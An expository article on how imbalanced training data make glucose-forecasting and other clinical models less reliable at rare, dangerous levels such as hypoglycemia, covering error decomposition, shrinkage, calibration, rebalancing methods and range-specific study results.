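# Training-data imbalance across clinical ranges and the reliability of learned models in rare regimes

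## Clinical ranges and how unevenly patient data fill them

In medicine, training-data imbalance means that a model has learned from very unequal numbers of examples across the range of values it predicts. Most recorded values of blood glucose, blood pressure or blood potassium come from patients who are reasonably well at the time, and only a small share are at levels that can kill within hours. A model trained on these data can be accurate nearly all the time and still predict poorly at those dangerous levels, when patients most need a warning.

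Medicine divides these scales into clinical ranges, intervals that doctors treat as one condition. For example, glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) is hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose. A rare range is a clinical range that holds a small share of the training data, regardless of its medical importance. The problem is easiest to study with glucose data. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they take it by injection or pump. Many also wear a sensor under the skin that reports glucose every 5 to 15 minutes. These readings have produced a huge public record, which researchers have used to train many models.

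Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *MetaboNet-Bench*, compared eight ways of predicting glucose up to an hour ahead for pump users with type 1 diabetes. The most accurate was GluForecast, a neural network that uses past glucose, insulin doses and carbohydrates. Thirty minutes ahead, its typical error was 19.95 mg/dL, against 30.60 for a rule that extends the slope of the last 15 minutes in a straight line. In the lowest glucose range, however, the straight-line rule was more accurate than every other method for predictions up to 30 minutes ahead. This rule is not trained on patient data, so a shortage of low readings cannot affect it. The comparison does not prove that the shortage caused this result, because glucose that is about to be low is often already falling, which suits a straight line. But Jeffries and colleagues take the result as a sign that trained models may generalize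 poorly in this range.

The two error figures are root mean squared errors (RMSE), the usual single measure of accuracy for numerical predictions. RMSE is the square root of the average squared gap between each prediction ŷᵢ and the true value yᵢ, taken over all n predictions: RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²]. Each prediction has the same weight, so a clinical range counts in proportion to the number of readings in it. If 4% of readings are low and a model's RMSE is 20 mg/dL in every range, doubling the error on the low readings to 40 mg/dL raises the overall RMSE only to about 21.2. If the RMSE on the other 96% also fell from 20 to 18.7, the overall RMSE would stay at about 20 and would not reveal the larger error on low readings.

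### Why low glucose is the urgent range

The usual target glucose range for people with diabetes is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Readings below 70 are low and readings above 180 are high (hyperglycemia). Many studies count readings under about 54 separately, as severe lows. High glucose does most of its harm by damaging the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, though an extreme high can cause a life-threatening metabolic crisis. Low glucose causes harm faster, and Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, list confusion, seizure, coma and death among the effects of a severe low.

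Low blood glucose often results from the insulin treatment itself, and insulin can't be removed once it is in the body. A pump can stop delivering it, but the insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, and sugar eaten as a remedy takes time to absorb. Too small a dose can usually be corrected later, but too large a dose leaves limited time to act. The worst error a glucose predictor can make in the low range is therefore to predict too high a value, because this may hide a coming low or even prompt another dose.

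The useful measure of an alarm is how many lows it catches in time. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real events that an alarm catches. Namazi and Shakeri tested several forecasters on 21 children aged two to five. The network with the lowest RMSE for one-hour forecasts gave at least 15 minutes' warning of only 49.5% of the children's lows, at a setting that produced about two false alarms per child per day.

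### How full each range is

Cinar and Maleshkova (2025), in *Presenting DiaData for Research on Type 1 Diabetes*, merged 15 datasets from 2,510 people into one collection of 149.1 million glucose values at five-minute intervals. Of these, 6.2 million (about 4%) are low, 86.9 million are in the target range and 55.9 million (37%) are high. High values are common in this population, but in-range values outnumber low ones by roughly 14 to 1, and only about 1% of all values are at or below 54 mg/dL.

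The 6.2 million low values cover about 21,000 days, but they come from far fewer separate low episodes, because a low that lasts an hour yields twelve values that barely differ. Some of the values are also copies. About 43% of the collection comes from T1DiabetesGranada, a Spanish dataset whose sensors took a reading every 15 minutes, and Cinar and Maleshkova carried readings forward to fill the steps in between. The share of values in each range can still be read as a share of time. At most 2,510 people had these low episodes.

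Other datasets are similarly imbalanced, though the degree varies considerably. In *FedGlu*, Dave, Vyas and colleagues (2024) put the typical share of low readings at 2–10% and of high readings at 30–40%; among their own 125 patients, lows averaged 2.3%. The data behind a set of formally verified glucose networks, with about 6% low readings, fall in the middle of the 2–10% range. In *Glucose-ML*, Prioleau, Lu and Cui (2025) compared ten public datasets and found that the share of readings in the target range ran from 51% in DiaTrend, which covers people with type 1 diabetes, to 97.6% in BIG IDEAs, whose 16 participants had prediabetes or no diabetes. Low and high readings together make up at most 2.4% of BIG IDEAs, so a model could score very well on it while being useless in both ranges.

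The share also depends on what one counts. A single low reading is enough to make a whole night "hypoglycemic" under some definitions, so longer units look less imbalanced:

- By prediction point: Khokhar, Gravino and Palomba (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Short-Term Glycemic Risk Prediction Using an Anchor Based Comparative Framework*, cut T1DiabetesGranada into 5.5 million points in time, about an hour apart, and checked what followed each one. Glucose went low within 30 minutes of 5.76% of the points, within 60 minutes of 7.66% and within 120 minutes of 11.07%. For high glucose the figures were 37.98%, 42.45% and 50.23%.
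- By night: *Beyond Glucose-Only Assessment* (2025) gives one low night for every 5.5 normal ones in a small dataset of children, and one for every 2.1 in OhioT1DM, a public dataset of 12 people that researchers use heavily.
- By week: in *Tipping the Balance* (2026), 9.6% of 27,829 weeks from 205 people had more than 4% of the time below range.

That 4% is the clinical limit above which doctors regard a person's exposure to low glucose as a problem worth acting on. A figure like "4% low" depends on the sensor as well as the population, and the brand of sensor can determine whether a person exceeds the limit. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (Tekwe, Oladuti and colleagues, 2026) looked at 45 people who wore two brands at the same time. The FreeStyle Libre Pro showed 17 of them spending more than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, while the Dexcom G6 Pro showed none. This is relevant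 to DiaData because the participants in its largest component wore Libre sensors, though of other models.

The same alarm has a lower positive predictive value, the share of alarms followed by a real event, when events are rarer. Consider a hypothetical alarm that catches 90% of events and goes off wrongly at 5% of the points where no event follows. At the T1DiabetesGranada rate for lows within 30 minutes, 10,000 points contain 576 events. The alarm catches 518 of them and raises 471 false alarms, so its positive predictive value is 52%. At the rate for highs, 3,798 events in 10,000 points, the value is 92%.

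Many models output a risk instead of an alarm. These can be judged by their calibration, which is how well predicted values or risks agree with what happens on average when the model predicts them. If a well-calibrated model puts the risk of a low at 20%, a low follows about one time in five. Khokhar and colleagues sort predictions into ten bands of risk, measure the gap between predicted and actual frequency in each, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the band. When lows follow fewer than 6% of points, most predictions from a decent model fall in the bottom band, so the average mainly describes people who were in little danger. Khokhar and colleagues also compute the largest gap in any single band, which is not weighted this way but is noisy if the band contains few predictions.

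Counts for other quantities need more careful interpretation because the measurements do not always come from a sensor. *Tipping the Balance* includes 1,768 measurements of ketones, acids that build up when the body runs short of insulin, and 21.6% of them were elevated. People tend to test for ketones when they suspect a problem, which probably raises the share. Similarly, blood potassium is measured only when someone orders the test, so the share of abnormal values depends on who was tested as well as who was ill. Blood pressure during surgery is more like glucose, since a monitor can record it throughout.

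### Why dangerous readings are scarce

The data are imbalanced mainly because treatment works. Doctors ask people with diabetes to keep more than 70% of their readings in the target range, and Jeffries and colleagues trace the imbalance directly to that goal. Automated insulin pumps add to it, because some of them suspend delivery when they predict a low. Better care therefore produces fewer examples of the lows it prevents, and collecting more data from well-treated patients adds in-range readings much faster than low ones.

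When a low does happen, the person usually drinks juice, a parent wakes up and helps, or the pump stops delivering insulin. The record then shows the start of the low and the rescue. It seldom shows what an alarm has to predict, which is how far and for how long glucose would have fallen without intervention.

Common sensors also report numbers only from 40 to 400 mg/dL and show "Low" or "High" outside that range. Dave and colleagues replaced these labels with 40 and 400 before training, so true values of 38 and 25 would both enter the data as 40. Faulty readings do extra harm at the low end of the scale because it has the fewest genuine readings to dilute them. Cinar and Maleshkova warn of such faults in their collection, where some values are an impossible zero.

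Researchers cannot ethically leave a patient's glucose at 35 mg/dL for hours to collect training data. They do lower volunteers' glucose on purpose in supervised laboratory studies, but these are small and brief. They can also recruit people who are prone to low glucose. DiaData includes one such study of 200 older adults, about half of whom had needed another person's help with a severe low in the past year. Participants wore sensors for about two weeks each, and the study supplies around 0.4% of DiaData's values.

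### Few examples, no examples, and examples from one treatment

People use the word "imbalance" for three different faults in training data, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

The simplest case is scarcity, in which the data include the range but contain few examples of it. The more specific the situation of interest, the fewer the examples. In one of the trials that Namazi and Shakeri used, the test group of 24 people had 32 lows that began within half an hour of a bolus, the larger single dose that people take for a meal or a correction. Those lows came from 11 people. More data of the same kind would help, and so might training that gives the few low readings extra weight.

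Some ranges are missing from the data because they were excluded by design. The developers of a commercial blood-pressure alarm, for example, trained it without the borderline pressures between clearly low and clearly normal. A study's eligibility rules can also exclude a range. One of the trials in DiaData admitted only children whose HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, was between 7% and 9%, which excluded those with the worst control. Giving rare examples extra weight does not help with an excluded range, because there are no examples to weight. If the test data lack the same range, the test results will not reveal the gap.

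The hardest fault to spot occurs when a range has plenty of examples, all recorded under one kind of treatment. Wolff, Aiello and colleagues (2026) pooled glucose and insulin records from 3,135 people in *MetaboNet*. They caution that each source study had its own purpose and may represent only one aspect of diabetes care. Several were trials of automated pumps, which give more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so large doses and high glucose occur together in the records. Namazi and Shakeri reproduced this in a simulator of adult patients. In the ordinary simulated records, more background insulin was associated with higher glucose afterwards (a correlation of 0.45). When they changed the dose and held everything else fixed, more insulin lowered glucose, as it should (−0.93).

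Six of the forecasters trained on the ordinary records got the direction wrong in more than 90% of cases when predicting how a change in background insulin would affect glucose four hours later. The periods of low glucose in such records have the same defect. They show what happens after a pump has already cut the insulin, and almost nothing about lows in which delivery continues. Ten times as many records from the same pump would repeat the pattern. To learn what insulin does, a model needs either data in which the dose varied for reasons other than the patient's glucose or knowledge of physiology from outside the data.

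## Why training on average error weakens a model in rare ranges

To train a prediction model, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the average error on the training data is as small as possible. The usual choice of error is the mean squared error (MSE), which is the RMSE before the square root. Because it is an average over all readings, it splits exactly into one term per clinical range:

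MSE = Σ pₖ × MSEₖ

Here pₖ is the share of readings in range k, and MSEₖ is the mean squared error within that range. Low readings have a small weight in the average, so large errors on them can go unnoticed in the overall RMSE, and the same small weight affects what the model learns. If a model's RMSE is 20 mg/dL on 96% of readings and 45 mg/dL on the 4% that are low, the overall RMSE is √(0.96 × 20² + 0.04 × 45²) = 21.6 mg/dL. Halving the error on low readings would be a large gain for patients, but it lowers the overall RMSE only to 20.1 mg/dL. Reducing the error on the other readings by about 8% has the same effect, so training on the average treats the two improvements as equal.

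Clémençon, Huet and Sabourin (2023), in *On Regression in Extreme Regions*, split the squared error in this way between ordinary and unusually large inputs. They warn that a model trained to minimize the total can predict very poorly on the large inputs. The problem also arises with other measures of error. Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs*, make the same split for models that predict a quantile, such as the level an outcome stays below 90% of the time.

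In *Imbalance in Regression Datasets*, Kowatsch, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on artificial data whose outcomes cluster around 0 and 1, then added more examples around 0 while keeping the number around 1 fixed. With equal numbers, the average error was 0.09 for the cluster at 1 and 0.10 overall. With 20 times as many examples around 0 as around 1, the overall error fell to 0.05, but the error for the cluster at 1 rose to 0.90, about the same as if the network had predicted 0 every time.

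A rare range's small weight in the average error does no harm if the model has unlimited data and can fit any function. Such a model can minimize squared error for all inputs at once by predicting, for each input, the average outcome among cases with the same input. Real models have limited data and flexibility, so they lose accuracy where errors add least to the average. Clinical ranges also usually sort cases by outcome, such as glucose an hour from now. The outcome is unknown when the prediction is made, so even the best possible model does worse on rare outcomes.

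### Shrinkage toward the mean

Suppose that true glucose has a mean of 150 mg/dL and a standard deviation (SD, the typical distance from the mean) of 50. The model's only input is a reading equal to true glucose plus a random error with an SD of 25. A straight-line prediction has the form

prediction = 150 + λ × (reading − 150)

The value of λ that minimizes squared error is the covariance of true glucose with the reading, divided by the variance of the reading. The random error is unrelated to true glucose, so the covariance equals the variance of true glucose, 50² = 2,500. The variance of the reading is 2,500 + 25² = 3,125. This gives λ = 2,500 / 3,125 = 0.8, so the best prediction is only 80% as far from the mean as the reading is. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, no curved formula does better.

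Patients whose true glucose is 50 have readings that average 50, so their predictions average 150 + 0.8 × (50 − 150) = 70. Half of them get a prediction above 70 and do not appear low.

This happens because a reading of 50 could come from someone at 75 with an error of −25 or from someone at 25 with an error of +25. The two errors are equally likely, but on this bell curve people at 75 outnumber people at 25 by about seven to one. Most readings of 50 therefore come from people whose true glucose is higher, and the average true glucose of everyone with that reading is 70.

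In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, Ting (2024) derived the general factor, λ = 1 / (1 + (noise/spread)²), to explain why models in astronomy underestimate high values and overestimate low ones. This factor does not depend on the number of training examples, so with ten times as many patients, the estimate of λ would be more precise, but λ would still be 0.8.

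Neural networks behave similarly. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, trained a network with more than 4,000 adjustable numbers on 1,000 examples of the relation y = 2x, with noise added to x. When the noise was as large as the spread of x, the predictions kept half the true variation, as a fitted straight line did. A penalty on large weights, a standard guard against overfitting, made no difference.

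The true values in that experiment were evenly spread, and Ting concludes that the bias has nothing to do with a shortage of extreme examples. That is right for a straight line, whose slope depends only on the noise and the spread of the true values. But with evenly spread values, a flexible model shrinks its predictions inward mainly near the two ends, because in the middle there are as many cases just above any reading as just below it. In patient data, the number of cases falls steeply toward the low range, and this imbalance makes the shrinkage caused by noise strong there.

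Better information reduces shrinkage. Averaging four readings with independent errors would raise λ to 0.94, and the model would then predict 56 on average for patients whose true value is 50. The gain would be smaller if successive sensor errors were correlated. Even a perfect sensor would not remove shrinkage from a forecast, because an unrecorded snack or walk changes later glucose. For any best squared-error prediction, the slope of predictions against true values equals the share of the variation in outcomes that the inputs explain. The inputs explain less of that variation when the forecast is further ahead, so longer-range forecasts shrink more.

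### Sorting by true value and sorting by prediction

The model in this example is well calibrated. Whenever it predicts 70, the reading was 50 and true glucose averages 70. Every other prediction also matches the average true glucose for its cases. Yet when the cases are sorted by true value, the model seems badly biased, with predictions 20 mg/dL too high for patients whose true glucose is 50.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses supermarket sales to explain the difference between sorting by prediction and sorting by outcome. A calibrated forecast matches average sales when days are grouped by what was forecast, but no forecast should be expected to do so when they are grouped by what was sold. For example, an item that sold nothing on a given day was always over-forecast, because expected sales are never below zero. Similarly, a model that predicts on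 a sensor's scale of 40 to 400 can only be too high or exactly right when the sensor shows 40.

Choosing test cases by their outcome can make a bad model look better than a good one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with an "extremist" forecast, which added a large constant to the best one. Over all cases, the best forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist forecast 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Likewise, a glucose model that predicted low values for everyone would do well if its developers tested it only on low readings.

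This affects how to read charts that plot error against the true value. Kowatsch and colleagues present one for a network trained on a dataset of abalone, a shellfish. The error is small around the common value of 10 and climbs almost linearly above it. They conclude that the network has learned to always predict the most common value. The chart alone can't establish that, because a calibrated model with weak inputs would also make larger errors toward the extremes.

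Evaluating an alarm requires sorting cases both by true value and by prediction. Sensitivity is the share of true lows that set off the alarm, and positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true lows. In the bell-curve example, about 550 of every 10,000 cases are truly below 70. An alarm that sounds when the prediction is below 70 goes off about 370 times and catches about 270 of those cases, or roughly half. Raising the threshold to 86 makes it go off about 760 times and catch about 410, or 75%. The model is the same at both thresholds, so the poor sensitivity at 70 comes from the choice of threshold.

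Sensitivity is therefore the right measure of how many patients an alarm will miss, provided the false alarms are reported with it. The average error among true lows is poor evidence that a model is faulty, and sorting patients by prediction is the proper test of calibration. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that predicts 150 for everyone in this population is perfectly calibrated but would never raise an alarm.

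### Errors that more data can and cannot remove

Shrinkage remains however many similar records a developer collects. Estimation error, the part that comes from having seen too few cases to learn the right relation, does fall with more data, but the data have to come from the rare range. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved a version of this for sorting cases into two classes. In their setting, one class is scarce in training and both are equally common in the test. They measure how much worse a method does than the best possible classifier, and show that for any method there is some problem on which this excess error is at least

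(1/600) × n^(−1/3)

where n is the number of examples from the scarce class. The number from the common class does not appear. Even with endless common examples, a learner knows exactly how common cases look but still has to guess how often rare ones look the same. Because of the cube root, halving the bound takes eight times as many rare examples.

This is a worst-case result about two classes, whereas glucose is a continuous scale. Nearby values resemble each other, so readings of 75 probably help a model learn about readings of 65. Chatterji and colleagues also consider a variant in which the link between input and outcome is the same in both groups. In that variant, common examples do help if the two groups' inputs overlap enough. In their tests of image classifiers, extra examples of the scarce class raised accuracy sharply, while extra examples of the common class added little.

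The hardest case is extrapolation, which means predicting for inputs outside the training data, as happens when a range is excluded. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, show that the data do not determine the average outcome there. Two curves can agree wherever there are data and differ by any amount elsewhere, so without a further assumption the error there has no limit, however large the sample.

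Every model that predicts outside its data makes such an assumption, often without anyone having chosen it. Models built from decision trees extend their last value as a flat line, so if the training inputs stopped at 70, they would give the same prediction for a reading of 40 as for one of 70. Pfister and Bühlmann instead assume that the curve's slope outside the data stays within the range of slopes found inside it. Suppose that the average outcome at a reading of 70 is 86, and that within the data it rises by between 0.6 and 1.0 mg/dL for each 1 mg/dL in the reading. Under their assumption, the average outcome at 40 must lie between 56 and 68. The interval widens with distance from the data, but the true value can still fall outside it if the body reacts differently at low glucose and the assumption fails.

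Clémençon et al. and Leroux et al. instead borrow an assumption from the statistics of extremes, that once inputs are large enough, only the proportions among them affect the outcome. A model can then learn from the largest observations and apply the result to still larger ones. Leroux et al. tried this on river flows in the Danube. The approach doesn't carry over directly to low glucose, because the theory covers quantities that can grow without limit and glucose cannot fall below zero.

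### Balanced MSE and the case against it

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, argue that squared error itself is the wrong target when data are imbalanced. Minimizing it amounts to fitting a bell curve around each prediction, so the model learns how likely each outcome y is, given the input x, in the training data. By Bayes' rule,

p_train(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p_train(y)

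The last factor is the frequency of the outcome in training. If all outcomes were equally common, this factor would be constant and would drop out. Because they are not, a model trained with squared error gives rare outcomes less probability than a model for balanced data would, so its predictions for low glucose are too high.

Ren and colleagues train the model to predict as if all outcomes were equally common. During training, they multiply the model's bell curve by the training frequencies and compare the result with the real outcome. They skip the multiplication when the model is in use. Their loss, Balanced MSE, is the usual squared error plus a term that penalizes predictions in ranges where training outcomes are common. They report smaller errors on rare values in image tasks such as estimating age from a photograph, but somewhat larger errors on common ones.

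In the glucose example, a balanced model would output the reading itself, because when all true values are equally common, the most likely true value for a reading of 50 is 50. The table compares the balanced model with the ordinary model in the original population, where some values are more common than others.

| | Ordinary squared error | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for patients truly at 50 | 70 | 50 |
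| Average true glucose when the prediction is 70 | 70 | 86 |
| RMSE for patients truly at 50 | 28.3 | 25.0 |
| RMSE over all patients | 22.4 | 25.0 |
| Share of lows caught by an alarm below 70 | 50% | 75% |
| Share of those alarms that are real | 74% | 54% |

The objection to Balanced MSE is that no clinic's patients are spread evenly across the clinical range. The ordinary model has the smaller error in the population it serves, and patients given a particular prediction have that value on average. It also matches the balanced model's sensitivity exactly when its alarm is set at 86, so the balanced model's gain doesn't come from new information. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) takes the same position on a network that estimates the infrared brightness and dust of 4,333 galaxies. The network overestimates the smallest values and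 underestimates the largest, but its estimates are unbiased when the galaxies are grouped by predicted value. The paper describes this pattern as an expected result of missing information and says it "should not be corrected for".

The synthetic test that Ren and colleagues use favors their method on this point. They add noise to the training data but not to the test data, where outcomes are evenly spread. A reading of 50 in the test therefore means a true value of 50, and any shrinkage is an error. Unlike the test data, a glucose sensor's readings are as noisy in use as they were during training.

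The objection is sound if training finds the best model for the population, but the clusters that Kowatsch and colleagues generated suggest that it may not. At an imbalance of 20 to 1, a network trained to name the cluster still recognized 57% of the rare cases, so the inputs contained usable information about them. Yet the network trained to predict the number had about the same error as always predicting 0. Shrinkage from ambiguous inputs would not by itself explain an error that large.

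A model that is optimal for the whole population also may not be optimal for everyone in it. Suppose a person's glucose varies as much as everyone else's but averages 110 instead of 150. At a reading of 50, the best prediction for this person is 62, but the model trained on the whole population still predicts 70. A model that is calibrated overall therefore predicts too high for people who are often low, and they most need the alarm.

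### Defining imbalance by relevance

The choice of loss determines how much each range of readings counts. Ordinary squared error weights each range by how often it occurs, while Balanced MSE, which treats outcomes as evenly spread, weights each range by its width. On a sensor scale of 40 to 400 mg/dL, Balanced MSE would give 8% of the weight to readings below 70 and 61% to readings above 180. Low readings would get more than the 4% they get in DiaData, but few doctors would choose those proportions.

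Kowatsch and colleagues propose making the choice explicit. The user assigns a relevance to every part of the scale. The data are balanced if any part that is at least as relevant as another is also at least as common. Under this definition, a gap in the data is harmless if nobody needs predictions there. If relevance equals frequency, every dataset is balanced, and anyone who trains a model on unweighted average error implicitly assumes this.

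Imbalance can be measured by comparing the cumulative distribution of relevance with that of the data. The Kolmogorov distance is the largest gap between the two curves. If a clinic gave 40% of the relevance to low glucose, a dataset with 4% low readings would have a gap of 36 percentage points at the 70 mg/dL boundary. The Wasserstein distance adds up the gap along the whole scale, so it also reflects how far apart the relevant and the common values are. In tests on three datasets, two of them medical, the Wasserstein distance had a correlation of 0.89 with a relevance-weighted error, against 0.63 for the Kolmogorov distance. Some of this correlation is expected, because the same relevance measure is used to calculate both the distances and the error weights.

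The definition doesn't specify who sets the relevance or where to apply it. Relevance can be used to weight the training error, or to set the alarm threshold while keeping the predictions calibrated. If a missed low is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the risk of a low exceeds 1 in 10. In the bell-curve example, this happens when the prediction falls below about 99 mg/dL. But the threshold can only be as good as the model's estimate of risk near the low range, which still depends on how many lows it was trained on.

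## Test results reported range by range

Researchers usually compare glucose predictors by a single error figure for the whole glucose scale. Mayo, Chepulis and Paul (2019), in *Glycemic-aware metrics and oversampling techniques for predicting blood glucose levels*, also calculated the error separately for low, normal and high glucose. They tested ten methods on six people from the OhioT1DM dataset, using two hours of sensor readings to predict the reading 30 minutes later. They trained each method on about six weeks of one person's data and tested it on the following two weeks. Across the six people, 3.4% of the training readings were low and 34.1% were high.

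Their measure was the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), which is the average gap between the prediction ŷᵢ and the true value yᵢ as a percentage of the true value:

MARD = (100/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ| / yᵢ

A linear model that used the readings, their squares and their products performed best overall, with a MARD of 10.19%, but its MARD was 26.01% on readings below 70 mg/dL. A small neural network trained on extra low and high examples had a MARD of 12.46% in that range. For a true value of 60 mg/dL, these are errors of about 16 and 7 mg/dL.

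The difference below 70 mg/dL was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but this evidence is weaker than it appears because Mayo and colleagues chose these two combinations of prediction method and training data from 40 based on their results. When they tested all 40 together, the differences were not significant below 70 mg/dL (p = 0.13), but they were significant in the other two ranges and over the whole scale.

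The extra examples came from oversampling, a form of rebalancing that adds examples from rare ranges until every range has as many as the normal one. Mayo and colleagues tried copying real examples and creating artificial ones between similar real ones. The five lowest errors below 70 mg/dL, from 12.46% to 14.85%, all came from neural networks with oversampling. The same networks without it had errors of at least 14.85%, so oversampling probably helped. But the significant comparison changed both the model and the training data, so it does not show how much each contributed. Oversampling also made the larger of the two networks less accurate in the normal range, where its MARD rose from 10.94% to at least 11.26%.

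Which range has the largest error depends partly on the measure. The linear model's MARD was 10.88% in the normal range and 8.74% in the high range, although high readings were only about half as common. In mg/dL, the high range has the larger error, because 8.74% of a reading of 220 is 19 and 10.88% of a reading of 120 is 13. The error of 16 mg/dL at a true value of 60 is thus smaller than the typical error on high readings, but it matters more because it can move a prediction from low to normal.

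### Lows caught and false alarms

By 2026, few forecasting studies had become easier to compare by range. *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels* (Cinar, van den Boom and Maleshkova, 2026) compared 44 glucose forecasting studies, mainly by overall RMSE. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, RMSE ranged from under 2 to nearly 28 mg/dL. About 70% of the datasets in these studies had 20 people or fewer, so even a good overall RMSE may depend on a few people who had many lows.

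Alarm studies are more informative because they have to report how many lows the alarms catch. According to Cinar and colleagues, most alarms catch 70–80% of lows but go off falsely too often. An alarm that Gadaleta and colleagues tested on 89 people caught 86% of lows half an hour ahead, with a positive predictive value of 36%. For severe lows, it caught 98%, with a positive predictive value of 32%. About two in three alarms were false in both cases. Severe lows are rarer, yet the alarm caught a larger share of them, so sensitivity doesn't always fall when there are fewer examples.

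According to the review, the shortage of low readings may explain the false alarms, though their rarity in the test data also lowers the positive predictive value of any alarm. Performance was also worse at a longer forecast horizon in another reviewed study. D'Antoni and colleagues predicted 81% of lows 15 minutes ahead but only 26% two hours ahead, and the positive predictive value fell from 77% to 22%.

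In *Deep Learning-Based Hypoglycemia Classification Across Multiple Prediction Horizons*, Cinar, Onwuchekwa and Maleshkova (2025) trained a single network to classify how soon hypoglycemia would occur, using eight-hour windows of glucose, insulin and movement data from all 12 people in OhioT1DM. They tested it on each person in turn after training it on the other 11. The table shows its average results and the total number of windows in each class.

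| Time until glucose is low | Windows | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already low | 5,708 | 96% | 98% |
| 5–15 minutes | 1,757 | 66% | 39% |
| 15–30 minutes | 1,611 | 49% | 16% |
| 30–60 minutes | 3,011 | 31% | 13% |
| 1–2 hours | 5,659 | 27% | 14% |
| 2–4 hours | 10,150 | 15% | 15% |
| 4–8 hours | 17,634 | 20% | 24% |
| 8–12 hours | 14,338 | 14% | 18% |
| 12–24 hours | 29,685 | 31% | 42% |

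The class in the top row is easy to predict because the last reading in the window already shows the low. In the rows below, the class for lows 12–24 hours ahead has 17 times as many windows as the class for lows 5–15 minutes ahead, but less than half the sensitivity. The amount of information in the inputs matters more here than the number of examples. A falling trend gives good warning of a low ten minutes away, whereas eight hours of readings contain little information about a low the next day.

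The comparison still does not show that having few training examples is harmless, because Cinar and colleagues weighted the classes during training so that each counted equally. A window from the 5–15 minute class had 17 times the weight of one from the 12–24 hour class. Without the weights, the models put most windows into the most common class.

The choice of classes also had a large effect. When the researchers dropped the classes more than four hours ahead and used four-hour windows, sensitivity for lows 2–4 hours away rose from 15% to 65%. The network no longer had to distinguish these windows from those in the later classes, and 2–4 hours became the most common class.

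### Hypoglycemia in a glucose foundation model

A foundation model learns general patterns from a large unlabeled dataset, and developers then adapt it to many tasks. In *GlucoFM*, Li, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) trained one on 109,066 hours of glucose readings from 477 people. The data include the BIG IDEAs dataset, in which almost every reading is in the target range.

In one test, a simple classifier had to recognize a person's traits from GlucoFM's summary of one day's readings. The score was ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50%. GlucoFM scored 90.7% for recognizing types of glucose pattern and between 72.8% and 78.7% for diabetes risk. For hypoglycemia it scored 59.2%, little better than guessing, and none of the 11 other models in the comparison scored above 59.6%.

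The hypoglycemia labels came from a dataset of people with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai, whose sensors took a reading every 15 minutes. Li and colleagues suggest that GlucoFM did worse on this dataset because such recordings were uncommon in its training data. The hypoglycemia label in this test also applies to the person as a whole, so the score does not measure how well the model would predict low glucose in the next half hour.

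Li and colleagues tested forecasts of glucose in the two hours after 874 meals. With full information about the meal and the person, the average error across all glucose levels was 21.9 mg/dL. Their main results do not break this error down by range. Since glucose usually rises after a meal, the test would include few low readings.

### Missed lows in a network's own training data

*An Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Network Architecture for Predictive Insulin Delivery* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports results for a group of windows that is both rare and dangerous. The units in a spiking network exchange brief pulses instead of continuous numbers, which could use much less energy on suitable hardware. Shrivastava estimates that this network would need about 79,000 times less energy per prediction than a standard recurrent network. The network is part of a software prototype that has not yet controlled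 a real insulin pump.

The data were 128,025 windows of 50 minutes each, two-thirds from OhioT1DM and one-third from a patient simulator. The network had to sort the windows into three levels of severity using ten summary features per window, such as the last reading, the slope and the share of readings below 70 mg/dL. Most of the labels came from a rule that assigned the highest severity if the last reading was below 54 or above 250 mg/dL, or if glucose was changing by more than 3 mg/dL per minute. Windows annotated as hypoglycemia in the dataset also got the highest severity, whatever the reading. Shrivastava describes these annotations as clinicians' judgments.

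On the main test, the spiking network caught 90.7% of the windows with the highest severity. But this class combines dangerously low and dangerously high glucose, which need opposite treatments, so we can't tell from this figure how many lows the network caught. The test windows came from simulated patients, with labels that followed the rule exactly. Two ordinary neural networks classified 99% of them correctly, against about 85% for the spiking network. Shrivastava attributes the gap to the way the spiking network turns its inputs into random pulses.

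Shrivastava then selected 426 windows from six real patients in which the last reading was still above 70 mg/dL but the dataset had a hypoglycemia annotation. The network gave the highest severity to 39 of them (9.2%). The simple threshold rule caught 71 (16.7%) because it also flags rapid changes and readings above 250 mg/dL. Both had a positive predictive value of 100%, but this was guaranteed because every window in the test was a positive case.

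The prototype also has a separate emergency detector that blocks insulin when glucose is falling quickly. By Shrivastava's figures, it responds to a fall of about 25 mg/dL per minute, more than eight times the rate at which the rule assigns the highest severity, so it would probably catch few of the lows that the network missed.

The network had not learned to recognize the 426 windows at all, even though they were in its training data, so the failure was not one of generalizing to new patients. Shrivastava attributes it to scarcity. The dataset's 895 annotated windows made up 0.8% of the training data, and the 426 with readings above 70 made up just under 0.4%. Shrivastava gave extra weight to the highest severity class during training, but the annotated windows were only about 4% of that class, so most of the extra weight went to windows that the threshold rule could already identify.

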